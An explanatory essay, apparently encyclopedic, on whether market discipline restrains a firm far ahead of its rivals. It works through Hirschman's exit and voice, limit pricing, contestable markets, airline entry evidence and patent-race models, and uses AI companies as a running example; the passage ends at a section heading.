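# Market discipline when one competitor is far ahead of all its rivals

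## What market discipline is, and the argument that it needs matched rivals

Market discipline is the restraint on a firm that comes from what it would lose if those it deals with went elsewhere. A baker expects that if she sells stale bread, some customers will try the bakery across the street, so she keeps her bread fresh even in weeks when no customer leaves. Bank regulators use the term more narrowly, for the pressure that depositors and lenders put on a bank by moving their money when it takes bad risks. Regulators worry that deposit insurance weakens this pressure. Depositors whose savings are safe either way have little reason to watch the bank, so the bank loses less by gambling.

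Economists apply the same idea to firms of every kind, and much of the ordinary case for letting companies set their own prices and standards depends on it. That case usually assumes several competitors of roughly similar ability. It is less clear what happens to the restraint when one competitor has a far better product or far lower costs than the rest. The question is somewhat urgent in artificial intelligence, where a few companies build the most capable systems and one of them could conceivably pull away from the others. But it is older than AI, and most of the evidence comes from other industries.

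### Who can go elsewhere

Customers are the obvious example. At the end of February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, agreed to put its AI on the US military's classified networks. Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude is a close rival, had refused the same deal on ethical grounds. *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295 per cent on 28 February. Two days later, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Claude had passed ChatGPT in Apple's store. A one-day jump in uninstalls is weak evidence of how many customers OpenAI lost for good, but it does show how quickly people leave when they can download a comparable product for free.

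Customers will go to some trouble to leave a bad supplier. In eighteenth-century British towns where a guild held the exclusive right to a trade, the workmanship could get so bad that townspeople ordered from craftsmen in the suburbs, who relied only on their reputation for business, and smuggled the goods in.

Rivals add a second pressure. When a firm charges too much or lets its product slip, a rival can profit by offering its customers something better. This matters because customers are often inattentive, and many will never work out that they are overpaying, but a competitor earns money by working it out and telling them.

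Suppliers and staff can also refuse a firm's terms. A supplier that the firm has paid late asks for cash in advance or sells to someone else. Skilled employees resign or demand more to stay, which quickly harms a firm whose main asset is a few hundred hard-to-replace people.

Finally, investors can sell their shares or decline to lend, which makes new capital more expensive and puts the managers' jobs at risk. Investors also make the other pressures felt sooner, because they sell today if they expect customers to leave next year. This is why economists usually measure market discipline by looking at share prices.

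### Leaving and complaining

All of these are forms of exit, the term the economist Albert Hirschman used in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) for withdrawing from a relationship with a person or an organisation. He contrasted it with voice, which is trying to change the organisation from within by complaining, petitioning or taking part in its decisions. If the relationship meets some vital need, a person can exit only by finding someone else who will meet it, so exit tends to depend on choice and competition. A person with nowhere else to go can still use voice, but it takes effort, and managers have most reason to listen to people who could leave.

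The large AI companies faced a good deal of voice, or protest from within, in the autumn of 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal messages to report a case where the staff won. At OpenAI, 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed. They say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, and that the dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes that account of its motive and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment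 to safety*).

Whichever account is right, these employees could back their petition with the option of leaving for a rival. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, and researchers with that kind of record can presumably move again. If only one company were doing frontier work, the same petition would probably carry less weight, because its signatories could leave only by giving up that work.

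### What discipline reaches

In the textbook case, market discipline acts on a firm's prices. It also acts on quality and on effort, meaning that managers keep costs down and staff answer the phone. A firm can also lose customers by failing to innovate while its rivals keep improving. Market discipline applies to honesty too, provided customers can find out when a firm has lied. This is hard with what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

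Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that firms that had published false accounts lost on average 38 per cent of their market value when the news broke. About a quarter of that loss came from investors correcting for the inflated figures, and just under a tenth from expected fines and settlements. They attribute the remaining two thirds to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would deal with the firm on worse terms from then on. This reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

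When a company harms only people outside the sale, its customers have no reason of their own to go elsewhere if the product is as good as before. A factory's customers, for example, do not drink from the river it pollutes. The best test of this comes from Britain, where for about a decade the financial regulators announced a case only once they had finished it, with the penalty in the same statement, so investors learned everything at once. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) examined 341 such announcements from 2001 to January 2011 and kept the 40 that concerned listed companies and were not affected by leaks or other news. They measured how far each firm's shares fell between the day before the announcement and the day after, relative to the change predicted from the wider market's movement. They then subtracted the fine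 and any compensation, and counted the rest as lost reputation.

In the 26 cases where the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by mis-selling a product, the reputational loss averaged 2.31 per cent of the firm's value. In the 14 cases where the victims were outsiders, for instance because a bank had weak controls against money laundering, there was no significant reputational loss. The fines do not explain this difference, since the average fine was somewhat higher in the cases with outside victims. Forty cases is a small sample, but the pattern held when Armour and colleagues doubled it by restoring cases they had excluded.

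The evidence on pollution looks similar. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental law lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the work on newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

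Market discipline mostly fails to prevent harm to people who aren't a firm's customers, however well matched the competitors are. The ChatGPT boycott is a partial exception, since the users who left objected to what a military might do with the technology, not to the chatbot itself. Outsiders can benefit in this way when a firm's customers take up their cause, but those customers still need a rival to switch to.

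### Share, lead and growing lead

Discussions of powerful firms often treat a large market share, a large lead and a growing lead as the same thing. Two hypothetical firms show why the first two are different.

Marsh Salt sells 90 per cent of the table salt in its country. Its one rival makes identical salt at the same cost and has enough idle plant to supply everybody. Marsh therefore has no lead over its rival, despite its large share, which it has because shoppers reach for the familiar packet. If Marsh raises its price by a fifth or lets grit into the salt, shoppers will switch to the rival's packet on the same shelf and lose nothing.

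Keller makes hospital scanners and has 40 per cent of sales. Its machine finds small tumours that every other scanner misses, but it is expensive, and many hospitals mostly look at broken bones, for which a cheaper scanner works just as well. If Keller is slow with repairs or doubles the service fee, a cancer hospital can complain, but it can't switch to another scanner without missing small tumours. Keller can therefore treat this hospital worse than Marsh can treat any of its customers, even though Keller has less than half the market.

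The example also shows that a firm's lead depends on what customers use the product for. Keller is far ahead for cancer hospitals but not ahead for fracture clinics, and a single figure for its lead would hide that. Discipline depends on what customers could do next, which market share doesn't measure because it counts past sales. Share is still relevant, because a large share can help a firm build a lead through scale or experience, and courts treat it as evidence of dominance, the legal term for a firm's power to act largely independently of its competitors and customers.

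Whether a lead is growing can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose the leader's product is worth 100 to some customer and the best follower's is worth 80, and both improve by half each year. After a year they are worth 150 and 120, so the gap in value has grown from 20 to 30. The ratio between them has not changed, and the follower still reaches each level of quality between six and seven months after the leader. The lead is therefore steady when measured in months, but a customer who switched to the follower would give up more value than a year ago.

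A firm's incentives also depend on whether its lead is growing or shrinking. A firm that is far ahead but losing ground has reason to keep its customers' goodwill, which it will need once they have a choice. Even a firm that is barely ahead can expect to need that goodwill less each year if its lead is growing.

### The argument

With these distinctions in place, the case for thinking that market discipline needs matched rivals is short:

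1. A market restrains a firm only through what the firm would lose by behaving badly.
2. The firm loses this only if those it deals with have an alternative nearly as good.
3. A competitor far ahead of all its rivals leaves them no such alternative.
4. So the market does not restrain that competitor.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Premise 1 is close to a definition. If a firm behaves well because its founders are decent, their decency restrains it, not the market. Nearly all the dispute is about premises 2 and 3.

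Both premises contain a phrase that is a matter of degree, and the two thresholds have to match. If a lead of a fifth makes a firm "far ahead", then an alternative that is a fifth worse must not count as "nearly as good", or the conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 3 also covers employees and investors, since they are among "those it deals with". A company whose product has no close rival may still be an ordinary place to work, so its engineers could have equally good offers elsewhere while its customers have none. Premise 3 would then be true for customers but false for engineers, and the conclusion would hold only for customers.

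Under this argument, market discipline requires matched rivals, but they may not be enough. In the British cases with outside victims, they evidently were not enough.

One objection to premise 2 is that even a poor alternative gives customers some protection. The cancer hospital would lose a great deal by giving up its Keller scanner, but it would still do so if Keller raised the price tenfold or left the machine broken for half the year. On this view, the leader can worsen its terms only until they cancel out its advantage over its rivals, and beyond that point it loses customers. A wider lead would then weaken the restraint but not remove it, so the conclusion's "does not restrain" is too strong.

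Other critics object to premise 3 because it counts only rivals already selling. In *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy*, Schumpeter (1950) argued that the competition that matters comes from new products and technologies, and that it works even as a threat: "It disciplines before it attacks." He argued that a businessman alone in his field still feels he has competitors, because someone may be about to enter it. Schumpeter thought that in the long run this would make such firms behave much as they would under full competition "in many cases, though not in all".

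Premise 3 may also be true on a given day but false over five years, if leads tend not to last. Schumpeter's newcomers arrive with a "decisive cost or quality advantage" and threaten the existence of established firms, so the same kind of lead that frees one firm from discipline also ends another's lead. A leader that expects to be overtaken, and whose customers will remember how it treated them, has something to lose by treating them badly now.

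The law can also restrain a leader. If a court orders the leader to license its technology to competitors, the order creates the alternative that premise 3 assumes is missing. If a regulator fines the leader for cheating its customers, all four lines of the argument can still be true, because the fine comes from outside the market. The fine does contradict a fifth line that people tend to add, which is that nothing restrains the leader at all.

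## How the next-best seller, present or waiting, limits a leader's price

Economists use an old model to work out how much a poor alternative protects buyers. It starts with two firms that make an identical product at the same cost, each able to supply the whole market, and buyers who choose whichever is cheaper. While both firms charge more than cost, either can take all of the other's customers by cutting its price slightly. The price therefore falls to cost, and buyers pay no more than they would with two hundred sellers. Tirole (1988), in *The Theory of Industrial Organization*, calls this the Bertrand paradox because it is hard to believe that firms in such small industries never manage to keep their prices above cost.

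If one of the two firms has lower costs, the other can profitably undercut it only when the price is above the other's own cost. The leader therefore charges just below the follower's cost, sells to every customer and keeps the difference between that price and its own cost.

A firm can lead without being better at production. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, suggest the case of a domestic firm whose foreign rivals have the same production cost but also pay a tariff or freight. The domestic price equals the rivals' cost including the tariff, so each extra dollar of tariff raises the price by a dollar. This continues until the price reaches the level the domestic firm would choose if it had no rivals.

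### A lead in cost

Suppose buyers want 100 − p units a year at a price of p, and every firm can make the product for 60 a unit. The price is then 60 and buyers take 40 units. The keenest buyer would have paid 100 and so saves 40, while the least keen saves nothing. The average saving is 20 a unit, so buyers save 800 in total, which economists call the buyers' surplus.

One firm now finds a way to make the product for 50. Without rivals it would charge 75, because with demand of this shape the most profitable price is halfway between the firm's cost and 100, the price at which the last buyer drops out. But its rivals stand ready to sell at 60, so it charges just under 60. The buyers' surplus is still 800, and the leader makes 10 on each of 40 units, or 400 a year. The rivals sell nothing, but if they disappeared, the price would rise to 75 and the buyers' surplus would fall to 312.5.

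As the leader's cost falls further, the price it would choose without rivals falls too. That price is 60 at a cost of 20 and 55 at a cost of 10. Once the leader's cost is below 20, rivals no longer limit its price, because it would charge less than 60 anyway.

| Who can make the product, and at what cost | Price | Buyers' surplus | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm at 60 | 60 | 800 | none |
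| Leader at 50, rivals at 60 | just under 60 | 800 | 400 |
| Leader at 20, rivals at 60 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Leader at 10, rivals at 60 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 2,025 |
| Two firms at 10 | 10 | 4,050 | none |

The distinction between these two ranges comes from Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He imagined an inventor who licenses a cheaper process to a competitive industry for a per-unit royalty. The firms can go back to the old process, so they will never pay a royalty larger than the saving. If the invention is moderate, the inventor charges exactly that saving, so the product's price stays the same and the inventor gets the whole benefit. Buyers gain only if the cut in cost is "sufficiently drastic" that the most profitable price lies below the old cost. Economists now call such inventions drastic, and a lead is drastic in the same sense when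 the leader's most profitable price lies below its rivals' cost.

In the example, buyers gain nothing as the leader's cost falls from 60 to 20. They start to gain only when it falls below 20, at which point the rivals no longer limit the leader's price. Buyers therefore do not always need matched rivals, since they are better off facing one unrestrained firm with a cost of 10 than any number of matched firms with a cost of 60.

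Buyers are still much worse off than they would be if a second firm also got its cost down to 10. That would add 3,250 to their surplus, while the lone leader adds only 212.5, about a fifteenth as much. Most of the difference goes to the leader as profit. The other 1,012.5 is lost to everyone, because some people would pay more than 10 for a unit but not 55, so the leader never makes those units.

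The right comparison depends on whether the second firm was ever a real possibility. If a rival could have had the new process within a year, buyers have lost a great deal. But if nobody would have developed it without the prospect of a large profit, buyers could never have had the 4,050, and the 1,012.5 they get is an improvement on 800.

The model also depends on some strong assumptions. Rivals hold the price at 60 only if they can supply the buyers, as Marsh Salt's rival could with its idle plant. Suppose the only follower can make just 4 units a year. A leader with a cost of 50 can let the follower sell those 4 to the keenest buyers and charge everyone else 73. The leader then sells 23 units and makes 529, more than the 400 it would earn by undercutting. A follower with a good product but little capacity therefore does little to limit the leader's price.

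Firms that compete year after year may also learn not to undercut each other. As Tirole points out, each firm in the basic model sets its price only once, so a firm that undercuts its rival never faces a response. A firm that expects undercutting to start a price war may prefer to share the customers at a high price. This can happen as easily between matched firms as between unequal ones.

*The thrango and the tiger* (Ronayne, 2026) describes work by Ronayne and David Myatt in which some buyers always go to the same seller and others look for the cheapest. When there are plenty of loyal buyers, prices vary between shops, and the same face wash costs €11 in one and €6 in another. As loyal buyers become scarce, the firm with the lowest cost ends up setting its price equal to the second-lowest cost and winning nearly all the buyers who compare prices. The other firms cannot profitably match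 that price, so they post high ones, often as high as a monopolist's, and rely on the occasional customer who doesn't compare.

In such a market, the price at which a follower would be willing to sell restrains the leader, though that price may not be posted anywhere. If the leader raised its own price, it would start losing shoppers almost at once, even though someone who looked only at price tags would conclude that it could go much higher before meeting any competition.

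### A lead in quality

Many leaders are ahead in quality. Suppose either firm can make a unit for 20, and each buyer wants one unit. The follower's product is worth 100 to a buyer and the leader's is worth 120. The follower can cut its price to 20 without losing money, which would leave the buyer 80 better off. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it charges 40, which also leaves the buyer 80 better off.

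Suppose the leader's product improves until it is worth 1,000, while the follower's stays the same. The buyer can still get 80 from the follower, so the leader charges 920 and again leaves the buyer 80. The buyer is no better off than before, even though the leader's product is worth more than eight times as much. If the follower had kept up, the price would be 20 and the buyer would keep 980.

The alternative guarantees buyers a minimum gain, but not a share of any improvement in the leader's product. Buyers do get the full benefit when the follower improves. If its product becomes worth 110, the leader has to cut its price from 920 to 910, and every buyer gains 10 even though none of them buys the follower's product.

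No lead can be drastic in this example. However good the leader's product becomes, the leader would charge 80 more for it if the follower were not there. In the cost example, the leader eventually cut its price to attract new buyers. Here everybody already buys the product and values it equally, so the leader has nothing to gain from a cut. Most real markets presumably lie between these two examples.

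The leader can also use its advantage in ways other than charging a high price. With the product worth 1,000, it could charge 500 and let its service deteriorate until the product was worth only 580, and buyers would still do no better with the follower. A moderate price is therefore weak evidence that a leader is under much pressure. The critics of premise 2 are right that even a poor alternative sets a limit, but a gap of 900 still leaves the leader a lot of room to raise its price or let its service decline.

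This assumes that another firm sells the alternative. If the leader owned both products, it could charge 100 for the worse one and 1,000 for the better one, and the buyer would gain nothing either way, which is one reason to worry when leaders buy young rivals. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, study a more realistic version in which buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. In their model, a cheaper, plainer product joins an established one, as disposable cameras joined ordinary ones. They compare a monopolist that controls both products with markets where different firms sell them. Buyers did worse under the monopolist in every case they analysed, including those where only the monopolist would have found the new product worth introducing.

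### When the follower closes

In both examples the follower sells nothing and waits, at no expense, in case the leader charges too much. A real company in that position has to pay rent and salaries, and will eventually close.

When it does, the leader with a cost of 50 raises its price from 60 to 75. In the quality example, the price rises from 40 to 120, or from 920 to 1,000, and the buyer loses its 80. Only the leader with a drastic cost advantage keeps its price the same. For some products, units already sold remain an alternative, which is why Intel has to compete with its own old chips. A customer who needs a new service every day doesn't have that alternative.

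Buyers as a group would pay to keep the follower in business. In the cost example, its presence is worth 487.5 a year to them, the difference between a surplus of 800 and one of 312.5. But each buyer gets this benefit whether or not they contribute, so each will buy from the leader and hope that others support the follower. A very large buyer may split its orders to keep a second supplier going. Otherwise, the follower is most likely to survive by selling to customers who gain little from the leader's advantage. The fracture clinics that buy ordinary scanners keep Keller's rivals in business, so the cancer hospitals have a fallback without paying to maintain it.

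A higher price also won't necessarily attract another firm. Tirole observes that if firms compete as fiercely as in the basic model and entry has any fixed cost, a second firm with the same costs as the first will stay out. It expects the price to fall to cost as soon as it enters, so it would never recover what it spent to enter. The prospect of fierce competition can therefore leave a market with only one firm.

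If both firms are already in the market, they may fight over which of them has to leave. Suppose each has costs of 50 a unit plus 400 a year for its plant. While both are open, the price is 50 and each loses 400 a year. If one leaves, the other can charge 75 and make 625 a year before paying for the plant and 225 after, so each has some reason to stay and hope that the other quits. In Tirole's solution, with interest at 5 per cent, each firm has a little under a 9 per cent chance of quitting in any given year. The fight therefore lasts between five and six years on average, after which the price rises to 75.

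That calculation is for equal firms. Tirole also gives a version in which neither firm knows the other's fixed costs, and in that version a firm with higher costs gives up sooner. A follower that everybody knows is far behind would probably leave much earlier than one that still had a chance of winning. If so, buyers get low prices for the shortest time where the lead is largest.

### Rivals who have not entered

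The price of 75 will not last if an outsider can enter the market and undercut it. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig built the theory of contestable markets on this possibility and set it out in a 1982 book. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982), a presidential address to the American Economic Association, presents the main result that a market with a single firm can perform almost as well as one with many.

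Suppose again that a firm pays 400 a year for its plant and 50 for each unit. At a price of 60 it sells 40 units, makes 10 on each and just covers the plant. If the only firm in the market charges 75, an outsider can rent a plant, charge 74, take all the customers, and leave with the profit when the price falls. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. The threat of it forces the firm to charge 60 every year, even if no outsider ever appears. The firm also has to run its business efficiently, because an outsider could profit from any waste. Without a subsidy, buyers cannot expect a lower price, because a firm that charged less than 60 would lose money.

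The argument depends on an outsider being able to do what the incumbent does. Baumol uses "free entry" to mean that the newcomer has no disadvantage in "production technique or perceived product quality". Entry may be expensive, as long as it costs the newcomer no more than it cost the incumbent.

For the threat of entry to limit the leader's price, an outsider must also be able to enter and leave without loss. An airline that abandons a route can fly its aircraft somewhere else or sell them, but a railway that abandons a line has little other use for the embankments. If newcomers can't recover their money when they leave, a brief opportunity is no use to them, and the incumbent can safely ignore them.

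Finally, the newcomer must be able to earn its profit before the incumbent changes its price. Baumol assumes that potential entrants judge their prospects by the prices they see before they enter. That would be strange if the incumbent could change its prices overnight, and Tirole reports the objection that firms can usually change prices faster than productive capacity. A firm that wants to compete with a railway has to buy land and lay track, and the railway can change its fares long before the new firm runs its first train.

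The assumption of equal technology fails by definition when one firm has a lead. An outsider that can only make the product the old way, at 60 a unit plus 300 a year for its plant, breaks even at a price of 70. The threat of its entry keeps a leader with a unit cost of 50 from charging 75, but it cannot push the price below 70. A leader with a unit cost of 10 charges 55 as before, so the outsider has no effect. A waiting entrant is therefore like any other follower, except that it must also pay to set up.

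Contestability answers worries about a large market share well, but it doesn't answer premise 3. The threat of entry by anyone with a salt pan and a lorry could keep Marsh Salt's price down, but a newcomer can't rent a plant for a year and make a scanner as good as Keller's. Schumpeter's newcomers brought an advantage of their own, rather than the equal access to existing technology that contestability depends on.

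Baumol offered perfect contestability as a standard for judging real markets, which he said are "rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable". Four years later, in *Contestability*, Baumol and Willig (1986) made the still fairly modest claim that the analysis had justified deregulation or immunity from antitrust law in some special situations. Others were less careful, and according to Stefanadis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, contestability became a favourite argument of incumbent monopolists in antitrust cases.

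William Shepherd, an economist who had advised the US government on antitrust, attacked the theory in 1984. He thought even its name was misleading, because nobody in a contestable market contests anything. The incumbent either keeps its price down or loses all its customers at once. He proposed calling it "ultra-free entry". In *Contestability vs. Competition* (Shepherd, 1995), he argued that the theory's key assumptions are extremely strict, that two of them conflict, and that its conclusions fail if the assumptions are even slightly off.

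Entry is unlikely to be both large and unanswered. An incumbent might well overlook a newcomer that takes 1 per cent of its customers, but such a small newcomer does little to limit its price. If the newcomer threatens to take every customer, the incumbent will surely react, and the newcomer then cannot count on the old price.

The example shows this lack of robustness, because a small change in its assumptions moves the price from the best that buyers could hope for to the worst. Suppose that the incumbent can cut its price on the day a newcomer opens, and that the newcomer cannot recover quite everything it spent on setting up. The newcomer expects the price to fall to 50 and stay there until one of them gives up, so it will probably keep away, and the incumbent will go on charging 75.

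Shepherd's criticism does not entirely settle the matter. Tirole describes a model in which prices respond at once but the incumbent is committed to its plant only for a short time. A newcomer then has to bear losses only briefly before the incumbent's commitment ends and the incumbent leaves. High profits would make those losses worthwhile, so the incumbent keeps its price close to break-even. How well the threat of entry works depends on how long each side would have to endure a price war. But in this model too, both sides have the same technology.

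In *Concepts of Competition and Efficient Policy in the Telecommunications Sector*, a chapter about the American telephone monopoly, Shepherd also estimates the size of potential competition. He treats an outsider with an even chance of entering and trying for 8 per cent of the market as equivalent to a firm that already has 4 per cent and is trying to double it. By this measure, a possible entrant usually matters little. He also held that a firm with more than 40 or 50 per cent of sales and no close rival nearly always has a great deal of market power.

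This seems too simple. The follower in the cost example has no sales, yet it keeps the price at 60 instead of 75. Neither a forecast of the outsider's share nor a count of past sales captures this effect. Shepherd's complaint about the evidence is stronger. He found almost no evidence that potential entry matters more than actual competition, and a great deal to the contrary.

### The evidence from airlines

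Airlines were the most promising place to look for such evidence. The US government stopped setting fares and controlling routes in the late 1970s, and carriers seemed able to enter and leave a route cheaply. Elizabeth Bailey and Panzar pointed out in 1981 that the unrecoverable costs are mostly in runways and terminals, which cities pay for. Almost 70 per cent of routes had only one carrier. Bailey and Panzar found that these lone carriers set roughly competitive fares on long flights just after deregulation. Tirole, who summarises their findings, adds that Bailey and others later found higher fares where fewer airlines competed. The relationship was statistically strong but not very large.

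Neither result is decisive, because a route with one carrier differs from a route with four in many other ways, such as how many people want to fly on it. A better test would use a route where the threat of entry suddenly increases and nothing else changes.

In 2008, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson studied how the threat of a new competitor affects prices, using the growth of Southwest, a low-cost American airline. When Southwest already served one airport and began flying from a second, it became much more likely to start flying between the two soon. Goolsbee and Syverson compared the fares that established carriers charged on these routes before and after the threat appeared. The carriers cut their fares significantly before Southwest's first flight on the route, and these early cuts made up more than half of its total effect on their fares. The evidence was mixed on whether the carriers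 were trying to keep Southwest out or preparing for its arrival.

This is good evidence that a waiting rival can lower prices, and much better evidence than was available when Baumol gave his address. But it does not show that the routes were contestable in his sense. If they had been, fares would already have been as low as they could go, and Southwest's arrival at a second airport would have made no difference. The established carriers responded to one particular airline that already had staff and gates in both cities, and they had evidently not felt the same pressure from the general possibility of entry.

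Southwest also had lower costs than the carriers it threatened, so the study shows what happens when a potential entrant is at least as capable as the firms already in the market. But there is no reason to expect a leader whose potential entrants are all far behind to cut its price when one of them opens an office nearby.

### Competition for the whole market

An outsider might risk costs it cannot recover if it could sign up customers before building anything. With enough customers signed, it would know its revenue in advance, and the incumbent could not win them back with a sudden price cut. Stefanadis therefore argues that a market with large unrecoverable costs can be contestable, depending on how expensive such contracts are to arrange.

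An incumbent can also make entry less likely by signing customers to contracts. Tirole sets out a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which a buyer values a product at 100, the incumbent makes it for 50, and a potential entrant's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the entrant's cost is below the incumbent's, competition brings the price down to 50. Otherwise the buyer pays 100, so the average price is 75. The incumbent then offers a contract at a price of 75, with a penalty of 50 if the buyer goes elsewhere. The buyer accepts because it is no worse off on average. But an entrant must now charge 25 or less to make up for the penalty, so its chance of entering falls from a half to a quarter.

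With many buyers the effect can be stronger. If an entrant has fixed costs to cover, each customer who signs leaves it a smaller market and so weakens the threat of entry that protected all the buyers. This harms the customers who have not signed. Once most have signed, a buyer who refuses has no other seller to turn to and may have to pay the full 100.

Buyers can avoid this if they act together. Harold Demsetz proposed a way in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), which Stiglitz (1987) counts among the antecedents of the contestability view. Demsetz pointed out that even if a second set of water pipes would be wasteful for a town, several companies can bid for the right to lay the only set. If the town gives the contract to whichever company promises customers the lowest price, rivalry between the bidders can keep the price down even though only one of them will supply water. Economists call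 this competition for the market, as opposed to competition in it.

Demsetz knew that the auction works only if many bidders have access to what they need to do the work and cannot collude. When the bidders are unequal, the result is the same as in the cost example. If most can do the work for 60 a unit and one can do it for 50, that one will win by bidding just under 60. If its cost is 10, it will bid 55, and if it is the only bidder and its cost is 50, it will ask for 75. The losing bidders don't need factories or sales, but the auction still needs a second bidder who is nearly as good as the first.

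The contest also ends when the town signs the contract. Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described the same problem with military aircraft in a comment published alongside Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, American aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money, and the Army Air Corps flew them against one another. The winner got a production contract and the others lost what they had spent. By the early 1960s, developing a new aircraft or missile could cost between half a billion and two billion dollars, so the companies competed with drawings and estimates instead, which tended to be optimistic. After the Air Force chose a winner, it usually had one supplier whose costs it had agreed to pay, and it had to supervise that supplier far more closely than an ordinary customer would.

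Arrow was a little more hopeful about such contracts. He noted that the government considers past performance when it awards the next contract, so a contractor still has some reason to do good work. That incentive exists only if another company could take over. If no other company knows how to build the next aircraft, the same contractor will get the job no matter how it performed on the last one.

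## Whether leader and followers keep trying when the gap is wide

A follower usually has to spend money every year to stay within reach of the leader. If it stops improving its product, the buyer's next-best option gets no better, and the leader can charge for the full value of every later improvement. The leader may also ease off, and then buyers get no improvements from either firm. How well competition works over several years therefore depends on whether each firm still thinks improving is worth the effort. Economists call the fall in a follower's effort when catching up looks unlikely or unrewarding the discouragement effect.

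### How a small head start can end a race

Much of the theory began with patent races, in which firms work towards the same invention and the first to finish takes the whole reward. In 1983 Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed that a tiny head start can decide such a race. This holds when firms can watch each other's progress and the follower cannot leapfrog the leader (overtake it in one jump).

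Suppose a patent is worth 100 and takes ten months of work at 8 a month, and that no firm can work any faster. One firm starts a week before the other. If both carry on, the leader finishes first and makes a profit of 20, while the follower spends nearly 80 and gets nothing. The follower can't expect the leader to quit, because the leader can see that it is ahead and that finishing will cost less than 100. A sensible follower therefore never starts, and the leader no longer has to hurry because it has no rival.

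The conclusion changes if followers can leapfrog the leader. Suppose any firm can spend 5 on an attempt that has a one-in-ten chance of producing the invention at once. The attempt brings in 10 on average, however far behind the firm is, so the follower still tries. Fudenberg and his co-authors also found that a race can stay competitive when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because the follower may get ahead before the leader notices.

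### A race with three positions

Firms in most industries compete through a long series of improvements, and a firm that loses one round can try to win the next. *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2022) begins with a simple model of such a contest between two firms. When the firms are level, each earns 1/2 a year. A firm that is one step ahead earns 1 a year, and the follower earns nothing. If the leader gets two steps ahead, its lead becomes permanent and it earns 1 a year forever. Either firm can advance faster by spending more on research, but doubling its expected pace quadruples the cost.

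The leader earns no more when it is two steps ahead than when it is one step ahead, so its only reason to do research is to make its lead permanent. It will spend more on this when the interest rate is low, because future profits are then worth more today. A permanent lead that earns 1 a year is worth 10 at an interest rate of 10 per cent and 50 at 2 per cent.

A lower rate encourages both firms, but it encourages the leader more. The leader's next step ends the contest in its favour, while the follower's only brings it level with the leader, and level firms compete hard for the lead.

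When the model is solved at 10 per cent, that fight roughly halves the value of two level firms. Each is worth about 2.5, but would be worth 5 if they agreed to stop all research and share the market for ever. A follower one step behind is worth 0.5, so it gains about 2 by drawing level. The leader is worth about 6.2 and gains about 3.8 by making its lead permanent. In this model each firm's effort, measured as the number of steps it can expect to take in a year, equals the gain from its next step, so the leader tries nearly twice as hard as the follower.

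| Interest rate | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Follower's chance of ending up as permanent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.54 | 0.56 | 25 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3.8 | 2.0 | 17 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 19.0 | 9.5 | 17 per cent |

Liu and colleagues prove that the difference between the two firms' efforts grows without limit as the interest rate approaches zero. The ratio of their efforts, however, approaches two to one. A follower one step behind keeps at least a one-in-six chance of eventually winning, so in this version it is at a disadvantage but never gives up.

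In the full model, a firm can get any number of steps ahead, and the follower can pick up some of the leader's technology without paying for it. A follower that falls far enough behind stops investing, because it would have to pass through every position in between before it could take the lead. The leader keeps investing for a while to build a buffer in case the follower catches up for free. Each extra step of buffer is worth less than the one before, so the leader eventually stops too. Liu and colleagues call this the "lazy monopolist" effect.

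At low interest rates, both firms keep trying at wider gaps, but the gap at which the leader stops grows faster than the gap at which the follower stops. As the rate approaches zero, the follower eventually gives up in nearly every market, and technology improves only about as fast as it spreads from leaders to followers.

Liu and colleagues fitted this model to the United States, where annual productivity growth fell from 1.10 per cent in 1984–2000 to 0.76 per cent in 2001–2016 while interest rates also fell. The close fit isn't much of a test, since they chose four numbers in the model to match four facts, including those two growth rates. More usefully, they then found that when rates were very low, cutting followers' research costs by a tenth did little for growth in the model, but speeding up the leak of technology by a tenth still helped.

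All this depends on followers having to catch up gradually. A follower that could jump straight past the leader would not first have to go through costly competition at parity, and low interest rates would encourage it as much as any other firm. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido confirming that growth rises as interest rates approach zero if followers can leapfrog. The three-position result still holds if leapfrogging is possible only some of the time.

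The model also assumes that the next step costs the leader the same no matter how far ahead the leader is. If a lead made further progress cheaper, as could happen when an AI company's systems do much of its research, followers would presumably give up sooner.

A follower may also learn less when the same firm is always in front, though this is a conjecture. When firms take turns in the lead, a follower can compare several methods that worked and see what they have in common. If it has only one leader to copy, it may struggle to tell which of the leader's practices matter.

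### British patents and a laboratory race

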